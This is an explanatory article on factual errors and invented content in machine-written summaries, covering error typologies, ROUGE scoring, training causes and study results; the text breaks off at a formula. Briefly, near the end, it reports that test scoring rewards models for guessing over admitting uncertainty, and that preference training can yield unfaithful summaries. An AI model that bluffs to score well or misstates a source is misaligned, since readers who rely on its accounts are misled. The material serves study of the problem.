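# Factual errors and invented content in machine-written summaries, and the case for highlighting the source in legal and other high-stakes documents

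## What is abstractive summarization, and what counts as an error in it?

In automatic summarization, a computer program condenses a document, called the source, into a shorter text that keeps its main information. Extractive summarization copies sentences or phrases unchanged from the source, while abstractive summarization writes new sentences, which may use words that don't appear in the source. Chatbots normally write abstractive summaries. These summaries can add information that is not in the source or change what the source says, and researchers call such passages hallucinations.

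*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) builds its examples on a three-sentence news passage about vaccines. The first sentence reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the 2014 outbreak. The second says that to produce it, scientists had to sequence the DNA of Ebola, identify possible vaccines and show successful clinical trials. In the third, scientists say a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely that year, although trials have started. An extractive summarizer might return the first sentence unchanged. An abstractive one might write "Ebola vaccine took five years from outbreak to approval", which is correct and shorter but doesn't appear in the passage. Because it writes its own sentences, it could also wrongly state that the FDA rejected the vaccine.

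For a long time, most summarizers were extractive, copying text from the source. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) notes that copying large chunks guarantees a baseline of grammar and accuracy, but only a program that writes its own sentences can paraphrase and generalize. Neural networks made such programs workable.

### How a network writes a summary

Most neural summarizers of the 2010s, including See and colleagues' basic model, were encoder-decoder networks. The encoder turns the source into vectors (lists of numbers), and the decoder writes the summary from them word by word.

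1. The program cuts the source into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The encoder runs over them forwards and backwards and produces a vector *h*ᵢ for each token *i*, which reflects the token and its surroundings.
2. The decoder has a vector of its own, the state *s*ₜ, which changes with each word it writes. At step *t* the network scores every source token against *s*ₜ and converts the scores into weights *a*ᵢ that add up to 1. These weights are the attention: they set how much each source token counts towards the next word.
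3. The network adds up the source vectors in proportion to their weights, *h*\* = Σ *a*ᵢ*h*ᵢ, and from this sum and *s*ₜ it computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, which here holds 50,000 words.
4. The program picks a word, feeds it back into the decoder and goes round again until the summary ends.

For example, to write "Germany beat Argentina 2-0", the decoder may put much of its attention on "victorious" and "win" in the article and produce "beat", a word the article never uses. Choosing the word in step 4 is called decoding. The program can always take the most likely word, or it can keep several of the most probable partial summaries at each step, which is called beam search (See and colleagues kept four). Training adjusts the network so that each next word of a human-written reference summary becomes more probable. The penalty at each step is −log *P*(*w*\*), where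 *w*\* is the word the human wrote.

The results read well but can be badly wrong. In one of See and colleagues' test articles, Nigeria's newly elected president, Muhammadu Buhari, expects to thwart criminals and others who contribute to the country's instability. In the basic model's summary, his administration "is confident it will be able to destabilize nigeria's economy". The model also could not print his name, because neither part of it was in the vocabulary. Their remedy, the pointer-generator network, can also copy words straight from the source. At each step it computes a number *p* between 0 and 1 and uses it to mix two sets of probabilities: *P*(*w*) = *p* · *P*vocab(*w*) + (1 − *p*) · (the attention on all occurrences of *w* in the source). This fixed both errors on the Nigerian article. Copying makes single words more likely to be right, but a sentence made of correctly copied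 words can still be false.

Most current language models have no separate encoder. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe GPT, Claude and Llama as decoder-only models, which predict how a text continues. The user supplies the source with an instruction to summarize it, and the continuation is the summary. In the book's example, the model is given "So long and thanks for" and assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" as the next word and 0.33 to "the". Greedy decoding always chooses the most probable word, here "all". Language models more commonly sample, drawing each word at random according to the probabilities, so "the" would come up about one time in three. The same source can therefore yield different summaries on different runs.

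The older encoder-decoder design has three attention modules, according to *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025): one relates source tokens to each other, one does the same for the output, and one links the output to the source. A decoder-only model does all of this in one module. Zhang and colleagues attribute the shift to decoder-only models to the success of the GPT models rather than to any failing of encoder-decoders, which did as well or better in their tests after both kinds were trained to follow instructions. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the older design as still useful for tasks where input and output are clearly separate. The similarities between the designs matter more for accuracy. Both choose each word by its probability given the source and the words so far, and neither has a built-in step that checks the finished sentence against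 the source.

### Faithful, factual and hallucinated

A statement in a summary is faithful if the source supports it and factual if it is true. A summary that repeats a newspaper's mistake is therefore faithful but not factual, and correcting the mistake would make it factual but unfaithful.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) defines a hallucination as any span of a summary that the source does not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the source do not count. The paper's example is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative MP who had just won his party's nomination for mayor of London. The article names Labour's Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival and Boris Johnson as the current mayor. Several neural networks each summarized the article in one sentence.

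One of them began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions both Khan and the office of mayor, but it doesn't say that he ever held the office. This is an intrinsic hallucination, one that misstates or wrongly combines what the source says. A pointer-generator network produced "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". The name "Nigel" does not appear in the article, so it is an extrinsic hallucination (something the source neither states nor implies), and it is false. An early GPT model gave the year of the contest as 2016. The article gives no year for the election, so "2016" is also extrinsic, but it is true and appears in the journalist's own reference summary. The GPT sentence also called the candidate "Zac Goldwin" and had him seeking the Labour nomination, so a reader could not tell from the sentence which of its additions to trust.

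Intrinsic hallucinations can also be true. Maynez and colleagues imagine a journalist who writes "President Obama" when summarizing an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting them.

Papers define these terms differently, so their error counts can mean different things. Pagnoni and colleagues call a summary factual when it agrees with the article, which they treat as the summary's whole "world". *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "intrinsic hallucination" for conflict with the given text and "extrinsic hallucination" for conflict with real-world knowledge. Under those definitions, "2016" would hardly count as a hallucination.

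A summary can also fail by omission, leaving out something the reader needed. Omission is not hallucination, because the source may fully support every remaining word, but it can change the meaning of what remains. For example, a summary of the earlier vaccine passage could keep the scientists' doubts about a COVID-19 vaccine and drop the clause on trials already under way. It would contain no false statement, but it would make the outlook seem bleaker than the source does.

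### Finer types of error

The intrinsic–extrinsic distinction classifies errors by where the wrong material came from. Pagnoni and colleagues' typology, known as FRANK after their dataset, also classifies them by which part of the statement is wrong. Each example below distorts the vaccine passage.

| Type of error | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | The action or relation | "The Ebola vaccine was rejected by the FDA in 2019." |
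| Entity | Who or what is involved | "The COVID-19 vaccine was approved by the FDA in 2019." |
| Circumstance | Time, place, manner or degree of certainty | "The first vaccine for Ebola was approved by the FDA in 2014." |
| Coreference | A pronoun with a wrong or missing referent | "They say a vaccine for COVID-19 is unlikely", straight after a sentence that mentions no scientists |
| Discourse link | The order or causal tie between statements | Scientists must "show successful human trials, then sequence the DNA of the virus" |
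| Out of article | Content absent from the source | "China has already started clinical trials of the COVID-19 vaccine." |
| Grammar | The sentence is too garbled to mean anything | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started." |

The out-of-article type is the same as extrinsic hallucination. The first five types tend to be intrinsic, and they are hard to spot because they use details from the source. The wrong year, 2014, appears in the passage, but as the year of the outbreak. The table has no row for omission because annotators who check a summary sentence by sentence see only what the summary includes.

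People agree more readily on whether a sentence is wrong than on what kind of error it contains. In a study by Pagnoni and colleagues, three crowd workers judged each of 4,942 summary sentences. Their agreement on whether a sentence was factual was 0.58 by Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement on the type of error was 0.39, even among sentences that all three had judged not factual.

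### Is a true addition an error?

Maynez and colleagues report that researchers have no consensus on additions like "2016". They themselves accept a hallucination if it makes for a better summary and is factual given the document and its background. They argue that people draw on what they know when they write summaries, and that a sports report is better when its author understands the game.

*Hallucinated but Factual!* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2022) also gives examples of summaries that add correct information missing from the source. One article on asylum seekers refers only to "Mr Juncker", and the machine summary calls him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker, which is correct and helps readers who have forgotten who he was. In another article, Keira Knightley marries in Mazan, Provence, and the summary says the wedding was in France. Cao and colleagues class "France" as a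 factual hallucination, though plenty of readers would call it an inference, and the two are often this hard to distinguish.

In their third example, the added detail is wrong. A summary of an article on the anniversary of a hostage siege in Sydney places the siege at "the Waverley cafe", but it happened at the Lindt Cafe. "Waverley" looks as trustworthy as "European Commission President", and Cao and colleagues had to check outside sources such as Wikipedia to tell which addition was correct. A reader who must do the same for every name and date saves little time. Maynez and colleagues' own finding that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were wrong also weakens the case for allowing such additions.

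A better objection, which holds even if every addition is true, is that some readers want to know what a document says and take a summary as a set of claims about it. Suppose a lease doesn't mention notice, but local law requires thirty days. A summary that lists "thirty days' notice" among the terms misreports the lease, even though it is correct about the law, and a tenant who relies on it will look for a clause that does not exist. Pagnoni and colleagues take the strict view that a summary should contain only what a reader can deduce from the source. *Averaging Bias* (2026) also takes a strict view. It instructs an automatic evaluator to require that the source support every factual claim and to count doubtful sentences as unfaithful.

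Other researchers have their own labels for such cases. *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of hallucinations by language models, has a "benign" class. Its examples include adding the first name "Joe" to a passage about President Biden, and saying that the University of Mississippi has a diverse student body when the source gives enrolment figures but doesn't describe them that way. A news reader would let that second example pass, but a lawyer checking what the university had said about itself should not. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) instead classifies a sentence by what supports it. A sentence is "Out-Dependent" if it follows from the source combined with outside knowledge. It is "Fabricated" if it doesn't follow from the source, with or without outside knowledge, and doesn't contradict it either. This scheme is more useful for legal work because it records that the support lies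 outside the document and leaves the reader to decide whether that matters.

### ROUGE, and how a false summary can score well

For years researchers ranked summarizers mainly by ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation). The method, described in *ROUGE* (2004), counts the units of text that a machine summary shares with summaries written by people. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order.

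The reference summary for the mayoral article reads "Zac Goldsmith will contest the 2016 London mayoral election for the conservatives" and ends by saying that this "has been announced". *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (2018), which introduced the dataset of BBC articles, gives scores for several summaries of the article, and Maynez and colleagues add more.

| Summary (shortened) | Does the article support it? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
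|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence copied from the article, about three other parties' candidates | Yes, but it omits Goldsmith | 34.1 | 20.5 | 34.1 |
| "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan has been chosen as the candidate" | No | 35.3 | 12.5 | 23.5 |
| "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor" | No | 45.7 | 6.1 | 28.6 |
| "Zac Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London" | No, he had only won the nomination | 53.3 | 21.4 | 26.7 |
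| "Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election" | Yes | 66.7 | 40.0 | 51.9 |

The score of 53.3% comes from counting matching words. The full summary has 14 words and the reference has 16. Eight match: "London", "mayoral", "Zac", "Goldsmith", "has", "been", "the" and "elected". "Elected", the one word that makes the sentence false, matches "election" because the program compares word stems, and it counts as much as "Goldsmith". Precision is 8/14, recall is 8/16, and the score is their harmonic mean, 2 × 8 / (14 + 16).

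ROUGE gets some things right on this article. It gives the best score to a faithful sentence and a low score to the copied sentence, which deserves one for leaving out the main character. ROUGE-L still ranks the copied sentence above the false report of a victory. But ROUGE compares a summary only with the reference, not with the source, so one wrong verb among many right words lowers the score very little. An added detail can also raise the score if it appears in the reference. Any program that supplies "2016" gets credit for a match, although the article never gives the year.

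Maynez and colleagues had people judge how faithful summaries were to their sources. ROUGE-1 had a rank correlation of 0.197 with those judgements, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean no relation. A score based on entailment, which estimates whether the summary must be true if the source is, had a correlation of 0.431.

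## Why do encoder-decoder summarizers write things the source does not say?

Training rewards an encoder-decoder summarizer for output that resembles the reference summary, as ROUGE does, and most explanations of hallucination start from this fact. Researchers developed them mainly in the early 2020s, using networks they had trained on a single dataset of articles and summaries.

### Training rewards resemblance to the reference

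In training, the network receives a source *D* and a reference summary with the words *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on. Training lowers this sum:

*L* = −Σₜ log *P*(*y*ₜ | *D*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

This is the per-word penalty from the previous section, summed over the whole reference. Researchers call it the log loss, and lowering it makes the reference more likely given the source. The formula uses *D* only to predict the next word, and no term measures whether *D* supports that word.

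Suppose a reference summary reads "The FDA approved the vaccine" and the network gives "approved" a probability of 0.8. The penalty is −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22, whether the remaining probability goes to "authorized", which would be faithful, or to "rejected". The formula also weights all words equally, so a low probability for "approved" adds no more to the penalty than an equally low one for "the". Maynez and colleagues note that a summary can be inconsistent with its source and still have a reasonable likelihood.

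The problem is worse when the reference contains a word that the source doesn't support, such as "2016" in the journalist's summary of the London mayoral article. A network that gives "2016" a probability of 0.05 at that point incurs a penalty of 3.0, while one that gives it 0.5 incurs only 0.69, so training pushes the network towards writing the year. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) likewise says that training on a non-factual word "encourages the model to hallucinate new content".

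In *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, Kang and Hashimoto (2020) point out that log loss works as it should when each source has a single correct reference. It causes problems when a source could have many references and some of them are invalid. The network must then give every reference some probability, because giving even one a probability of zero would make the total penalty infinite.

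### References that add facts

Invalid references are common because most references were not written as summaries. XSum, the dataset that contains the mayoral example, has 226,711 BBC articles. It uses the introductory sentence of each article as the reference and the rest as the source. The introduction often states things that the rest of the article does not repeat. Without its introduction, the mayoral article opens with "The Richmond Park and North Kingston MP", but the network is trained to reproduce a sentence that opens with his name. The other standard dataset, CNN/Daily Mail, uses the bullet points that the two news sites publish with their stories. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) describes both datasets as products of "incidental supervision".

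A small made-up case shows what such references do to a network. Imagine a dataset with many articles about elections, none of which gives the year. In 60% of the references the sentence ends with "in" and the year, and in the other 40% it simply stops. Nothing in the articles indicates which references will do which. If *q* is the probability that the network gives to going on with "in", its average penalty at this point is

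*L*(*q*) = −0.6 ln *q* − 0.4 ln(1 − *q*)

The penalty is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when 0.6/*q* = 0.4/(1 − *q*), or *q* = 0.6. The best-fitting network therefore adds a year as often as the journalists did, and its average penalty is 0.67. A more faithful network, with *q* = 0.01, would have an average penalty of 2.77.

Greedy decoding then adds a year every time, because 0.6 is more than 0.4. Only 60% of the references include a year, but all of the summaries do. If 40% of the references had included one, none of the summaries would. The network has learned to write a year after "in", but the article doesn't indicate which one. If the elections took place in several different years and the most common one accounts for 30% of them, greedy decoding always writes that year and gets 70% of the summaries wrong. Yet every year in the references was correct, because the journalists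 knew the date.

Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, sort the causes of hallucination into data, training and inference (the stage at which the finished model writes), and say that causes from different stages can compound. In the election case, the 60% comes from the data, the model learns it in training, and decoding at inference turns it into a certainty.

Real datasets have the same problem. Kang and Hashimoto read 300 headlines from Gigaword, a dataset for training headline writers, and found that 35% required facts absent from the accompanying text. In one pair, the text says that Microsoft is finally unveiling a new system for personal computers, and the headline says the company made the upgrade available to businesses "Thursday". They argue that a network that gives "Thursday" a high probability here must also invent dates for other articles. Headlines with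 new facts had an average log loss of 34.3, against 20.5 for headlines that followed from the text. Because the headlines with new facts contribute so much of the total loss, a network can lower it considerably by learning to add facts.

That gap does not appear everywhere. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024) found only a marginal difference in loss between clean and noisy references. The model had already been trained on XSum, and the difference may be small because that training made unsupported words almost as easy to predict as supported ones.

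Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, tracked this learning by saving copies of their networks at ten points during training and having each copy summarize 800 articles. On XSum, longer training gradually produced more factual errors, contrary to what they expected, because the networks learned to copy first and picked up the hallucinations in the references later. For example, one reference about a bomb scare in Belfast contains "package", which comes from the article, and "Party", which doesn't. The network learned to predict "package" with confidence early and "Party" only later. The ROUGE-1 score of one network rose from 41.9 a tenth of the way through training to 44.7 at the end, so a developer who watched only ROUGE would have kept training. Goyal and colleagues counted the errors with a program, so the upward trend is more reliable than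 any single error rate.

If the references cause the errors, removing unsupported words from training should make the errors less common. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* tested this by skipping words that an automatic checker had flagged, and the resulting summaries were more factual. This is stronger evidence than a resemblance between references and summaries, because only the training signal changed.

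### Language habits that outweigh the source

A decoder also learns which words tend to follow which, regardless of the source. One of the summaries of the mayoral article begins "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". UKIP's leader in those years was Nigel Farage, so the network had probably seen "UKIP leader Nigel" many times in its training articles. Nobody tested this explanation for that sentence, but researchers have measured the general effect.

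Xu and Durrett (2021), in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, examined which words a summarizer still produces without the source. They used BART, an encoder-decoder network pretrained to restore damaged passages from a very large body of general text, then fine-tuned on articles and their reference summaries. For every word of a summary, they compared the probabilities from the pretrained BART without the article, the fine-tuned BART without the article, and the fine-tuned BART with the article. If all three were nearly the same, the article had made little difference to that word.

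On XSum, the network could write 17.6% of the words without the article. After "Labour's Sadiq", for example, it was almost certain to write "Khan" with or without the article. The 17.6% is not an error rate, because about half of these words were prepositions, "the", "a" and the like, which any writer could supply without reading the source, and many of the names were correct. But a word the network can write without the article will be wrong whenever the article departs from the usual pattern. The network did need the article for another 69.6% of the words.

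Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, deliberately made articles depart from the usual pattern. One article describes Jung Lee as a well-known French writer born in Paris. BART, fine-tuned on XSum, summarized it as "Jung Lee is one of South Korea's best-known writers." For a systematic test, they collected the opening paragraphs of more than nine thousand Wikipedia biographies and replaced each person's name with one from another country, changing nothing else. In one biography, the French sprinter Antoine Richard was renamed Naoki Tsukahara but was still described as "a former athlete from France". BART's summary said Tsukahara was born in Tokyo to a Japanese father and a French mother.

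They also tested the pretrained networks without an article, by giving each one the sentence "[Name] is a citizen of ..." and checking whether it filled in the country the name came from. The table compares these guesses with the errors in the summaries. An error means that the summary gave the nationality associated with the name instead of the one in the article. PEGASUS, another pretrained summarizer, copies much longer stretches of the source.

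| Origin of the inserted name | BART guesses the country from the name alone | BART summaries with the wrong nationality | PEGASUS summaries with the wrong nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 14.3% | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| Africa | 35.3% | 3.7% | 1.6% |
| Europe | 54.5% | 13.1% | 1.4% |
| Asia | 71.2% | 27.1% | 4.6% |

The more strongly BART associated names with a country before it was given any article, the more often its summaries followed that association instead of the article. Across countries, the rank correlation was about 0.8 for both networks. *AdvSumm* (2025) also found high rates of this error for Asian nationalities in BART.

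Ladhak and colleagues repeated the test with names from outside Wikipedia and got a similar pattern, with error rates of 26% for Chinese names and 32% for Vietnamese ones, but only 2% for French and 4% for German ones. BART's memorizing the Wikipedia pages of the people whose names were inserted therefore does not alone explain the errors. Fine-tuning on cleaner reference summaries reduced the errors, and so did adjusting only a small part of the network during fine-tuning, which cut the overall rate from 12.9% to 6.7%. Neither change had much effect on the distribution of errors across countries, which pretraining largely determined.

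Errors like the one about Jung Lee don't fit neatly into the intrinsic–extrinsic distinction. "South Korea" comes from outside the article and also contradicts it.

Strong habits do not explain every invented name. Cao and colleagues checked 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers in 800 BART summaries of XSum articles, and estimated how probable each one was with and without the article. The false additions tended to have low probabilities in both cases, so an invention like "the Waverley cafe" is more likely to be a weak guess than a fixed association. It resembles the year in the election example, where the sentence needed a detail and the network had no good candidate.

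### Building on its own mistakes

During training, the network predicts each word from the correct beginning of the reference summary, a procedure called teacher forcing. When it writes a summary for a user, it has no reference and must continue from its own words. If one of those words is wrong, the network is in a situation that did not occur in training. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. For instance, if a summary begins "Former London mayor", only a former mayor's name can make the phrase true, but the network was not trained to recover from a false start.

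The best-known evidence comes from machine translation, which used the same kind of network and the same log loss. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained German-to-English systems on medical texts and tested them on medical texts, computing texts, legal texts, the Koran and film subtitles. Two native German speakers counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but had nothing to do with the original. Hallucinations made up 1–2% of translations of medical texts and 33–35% of translations of the other kinds. For example, a line from the Koran telling the reader not to listen to those who deny the truth became "Do not drive or use machines", a warning typical of medicine leaflets.

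To see why the system did not recover, Wang and Sennrich measured the probability it gave to each word of the correct translation and of an unrelated medical sentence. On the unfamiliar texts, the correct translation was clearly more probable only for the first few words. After that, the two were about equally probable, so there was little to stop a system that had started on the wrong sentence from finishing it.

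They then continued the training with Minimum Risk Training, a method that avoids teacher forcing. The system produces several complete translations, compares each with the reference and shifts probability towards the better ones. This reduced hallucinations on the unfamiliar texts from 35% to 29% in one version of the system and from 33% to 26% in another.

These figures support exposure bias as a limited cause, since most of the hallucinations remained after the training method changed. The new method also rewarded the similarity of whole sentences instead of the probability of single words, so part of the improvement may have come from that difference rather than from removing exposure bias. Wang and Sennrich describe exposure bias as partially to blame and cite earlier work arguing that researchers had overstated its role. Unfamiliar subject matter made a far larger difference than the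 training method. A summarizer trained on news may therefore hallucinate more when it summarizes a contract, although the size of the effect may differ between translation and summarization.

A more thorough search for the most probable output did not help either. Keeping 50 partial translations at each step instead of one raised the share of hallucinations in one system from 27% to 39%. The search was more likely to keep a wrong beginning past the first few words, and the words after it were then probable enough for that translation to be chosen.

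### Wrong connections between facts

The causes described so far mostly explain material that comes from outside the source. The error "former London mayor Sadiq Khan", however, wrongly combines details that are all in the article. To summarize the contest, the network has to draw on several passages and keep track of who holds which role.

Attention makes this kind of mix-up possible. When the network attends to "Khan" and "mayor" at once, the weighted sum of the source vectors reflects both words. Each vector carries some information about its surroundings, but adding them does not record whether the article connects the two words. Maynez and colleagues likewise suspect that networks make these errors when they represent the document poorly and fail to draw inferences across it.

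Cao and colleagues give another example. An article reports that Christopher Huxtable, "from Swansea", had been missing since a collapse in February and that workers had found his body. The summary places the accident at "the Swansea Bay Power Station", confusing his home town with the site of the accident.

Xu and Durrett measured how often a network has to combine sentences. They gave BART an article's sentences one at a time and recorded the highest probability it assigned to each summary word using any single sentence. On XSum the median was 0.96, so one sentence was usually enough. But for a quarter of the words, the highest probability was 0.69 or less, compared with 0.95 or less on CNN/Daily Mail. XSum's one-sentence summaries of whole articles therefore require more combining than CNN/Daily Mail's bullet points. The experiment did not test whether the words that needed combining were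 more often wrong.

### How often the summarizers of 2020 hallucinated

A study by Maynez and colleagues made the problem widely known. They drew 500 articles at random from the XSum test set and collected the journalist's reference summary of each, along with summaries from four systems. The systems were the pointer-generator network, a convolutional network (which processes text through sliding windows) and two Transformers, the attention-based design that current language models also use. One Transformer started training from random values and the other from BERT, a pretrained network. The researchers left out an early GPT model because of its poor automatic scores.

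After two pilot rounds of practice, three annotators read each of the 2,500 summaries beside its article and marked the words that the article did not support. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three had marked at least one word in common. Three annotators then used Wikipedia and Google to judge whether the hallucinated system summaries were true. They did not check the journalists' sentences, which the researchers presumed to be factual.

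| Author of the summary | Any hallucination | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Extrinsic, but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 75.3% | 19.9% | 63.3% | 2.2% |
| Convolutional network | 78.5% | 17.7% | 71.5% | 5.0% |
| Transformer, no pretraining | 79.3% | 19.1% | 68.1% | 3.4% |
| Transformer, pretrained | 73.1% | 16.9% | 64.1% | 6.6% |
| Journalist (reference) | 76.9% | 7.4% | 73.1% | not checked |

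All figures are shares of the 500 summaries, and a summary can contain both kinds of hallucination. About 94% of the summaries with extrinsic hallucinations were not true across the four systems, and about 90% were not true for the pretrained Transformer.

The journalists' row gives the best evidence about the causes. Their sentences contained unsupported material about as often as the machines' did, and extrinsic material more often than any machine's. A network that imitated these references perfectly would therefore write an unfaithful summary about three times in four. The high rates of extrinsic hallucination look like the result of learning successfully from unsuitable examples. But the networks did not learn to make their additions true, because the journalists had facts that the networks lacked.

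Imitating the reference summaries cannot explain how often the systems produced intrinsic hallucinations. These appeared in 16.9% to 19.9% of the systems' summaries, more than twice the journalists' 7.4%, and some of the journalists' cases were presumably harmless, like "President Obama". This was a failure of the networks themselves, and the copying mechanism did not help, since the pointer-generator had the fewest extrinsic hallucinations but the most intrinsic ones.

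The two Transformers differed mainly in pretraining, which lowered the share of hallucinated summaries from 79.3% to 73.1% and roughly doubled the share with true extrinsic additions. The pretrained model still guessed at content missing from the source, but its guesses were more often correct.

The figure of over 90% false reflects a strict standard. A summary counted as true only if all three annotators judged everything in it to be true, so one wrong surname made the whole summary false, even if the year in the same sentence was correct. Cao and colleagues judged names, dates and other details one by one, and used BART, a stronger network. About 30% of the details in its summaries were extrinsic hallucinations, and slightly more than half of those were true. Both studies used the same dataset, but they counted different things, so their figures do not contradict each other.

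These numbers also do not give a general error rate for machine summaries. Maynez and colleagues chose XSum partly because a single sentence is easy to annotate and because copying a sentence from the article works poorly there, so the network has to write its own. They reasoned that longer summaries would be harder still, so any problem on XSum must also occur elsewhere. It does, but far less often. In the 2023 study by Zhang and colleagues, annotators gave PEGASUS a faithfulness score of 0.57 on XSum and 0.97 on CNN/Daily Mail, where 1 means they found every summary faithful. The references scored 0.37 and 0.84. The same kind of network can therefore look unreliable or nearly faultless, depending on which references it learned from and what kind of summary it has to write.

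### Which causes still apply to prompted models

Most people now summarize a document by giving it to a general language model with an instruction, rather than using a summarizer trained on one dataset. The error rates from 2020 are therefore out of date, but not all of their causes have disappeared.

Divergent references have lost most of their influence, but they can still affect a model when they appear in its prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested an early instruction-following version of GPT-3 on 100 XSum articles. With only an instruction to summarize, it scored 0.97 for faithfulness. When the prompt also contained five XSum articles with their references, the score fell to 0.77. On CNN/Daily Mail, which has better references, adding five examples barely changed the score (0.99 to 0.98). The researchers did not retrain the model, so the examples must have caused the drop on XSum. If a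 law firm gives a model its own case notes as examples, and the lawyers wrote those notes with knowledge from outside the documents, the model may imitate them by inventing details.

Pretraining habits affect these models fully, because they have read far more than BART had. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) cites several studies in which language models fell back on stored knowledge despite having the relevant information in front of them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes hallucination as a competition between faithful and unfaithful associations. It cites work in which models judging whether a conclusion followed from a premise sometimes relied on whether the conclusion had appeared in their pretraining text. The risk is greatest when a document says something unusual, as in the case of the French writer Jung Lee. The effect doesn't appear in every part of summarizing.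 *Investigating Gender Bias in News Summarization* (2023), which covered both purpose-built summarizers and chat models, found no evidence that a person's gender influenced whether the summary included them. Where it did find bias, hallucinations were often involved.

Likelihood training also remains, since pretraining still fits a model to the distribution of existing text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that this leads to errors even if the training text contains none. They compare writing with an easier task, telling valid statements from invalid ones. Any language model can serve as a classifier for that task: it accepts a statement if its probability is above a threshold and rejects it otherwise. For a model without a prompt, their result is

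error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in classifying) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and invalid statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. They argue that δ is small after pretraining. Birthdays make |V|/|E| small as well, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A birthday also follows no pattern, so for dates that the training text never mentions, the classifier does no better than chance and is wrong half the time. The bound then says that nearly everything the model writes about those dates will be wrong. From the same argument they derive a rule of thumb: if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

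A summary that keeps to its source does not need such facts from memory, but a model draws on this kind of knowledge when it supplies a missing first name, date or place. Kalai and colleagues also explain why later training doesn't stop the guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues say little about summaries, so how far this guessing carries over to them is an open question. Training on people's preferences can also produce unfaithful summaries, according to *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026).

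Prompted models also base each new word partly on what they have already written. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) found that when these models summarize long documents, hallucinations are disproportionately common towards the end of the summary, and more so in longer summaries. This could happen because mistakes accumulate or because the model relies less on the source as the summary grows, and the pattern alone doesn't show which.

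Models also still struggle to combine distant facts, and the documents are now much longer than a BBC article. *Lost-in-the-Later* reports that models underuse relevant information that comes late in their input. If an exception on page 40 of a contract limits a promise on page 2, a model that gives page 40 too little weight may report the promise without the exception.

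## Have better training and larger models removed the errors?

Better training and larger models have made hallucinations rarer but have not removed them. Researchers have changed the network's design, the examples it learns from, the goal of its training and the way the finished model chooses words. Part of the improvement comes from models copying more of the source. The common practice of training models to fit people's preferences has made some models more likely to reverse what a document says.

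### Copying words and discarding bad examples

See and colleagues' 2017 pointer-generator network can copy words from the source instead of always choosing from its vocabulary. *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Dreyer, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compared it with four later systems on 600 CNN/Daily Mail articles. People judged whether one randomly chosen sentence from each summary was consistent with the article. The pointer-generator did best, with 92.5% of its sentences consistent, against 91.2% for BART. That gap is too small to mean much with 600 sentences each, but the older network still did as well as one with far more pretraining.

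The pointer-generator did so by rewording almost nothing. On a scale where 0% means the summary is all copied, its summaries scored 5.5% and BART's 16.8%. Copying therefore works well when a sentence from the article would make a good summary. On XSum, where a sentence from the article rarely makes a good summary, about three-quarters of the pointer-generator's summaries contained hallucinations.

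Kang and Hashimoto's remedy, loss truncation, changes which examples the network trains on rather than the network itself. The network first trains on all the examples until its log loss gives some indication of how unusual each reference is. Training then skips a set share of the examples with the highest loss. In their headline data, the skipped examples included many of the references with unsupported facts. People rated the resulting headlines as more factually accurate than those from networks trained in the usual way, and about as accurate as the journalists' own.

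A high loss is only a rough sign of a bad reference. A headline with a rare surname also has a high loss, even if the surname is in the text, and skipping such headlines teaches the network to avoid rare names. The method needs a clear gap in loss between good and bad references, and this gap was largely missing for the model already trained on XSum.

### Training on right and wrong summaries

Ordinary training shows a network only the summaries it should write. Preference training also shows it what to avoid. Each example consists of a source *x*, a preferred summary *y*⁺ and a rejected summary *y*⁻. The most common version, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), lowers this penalty:

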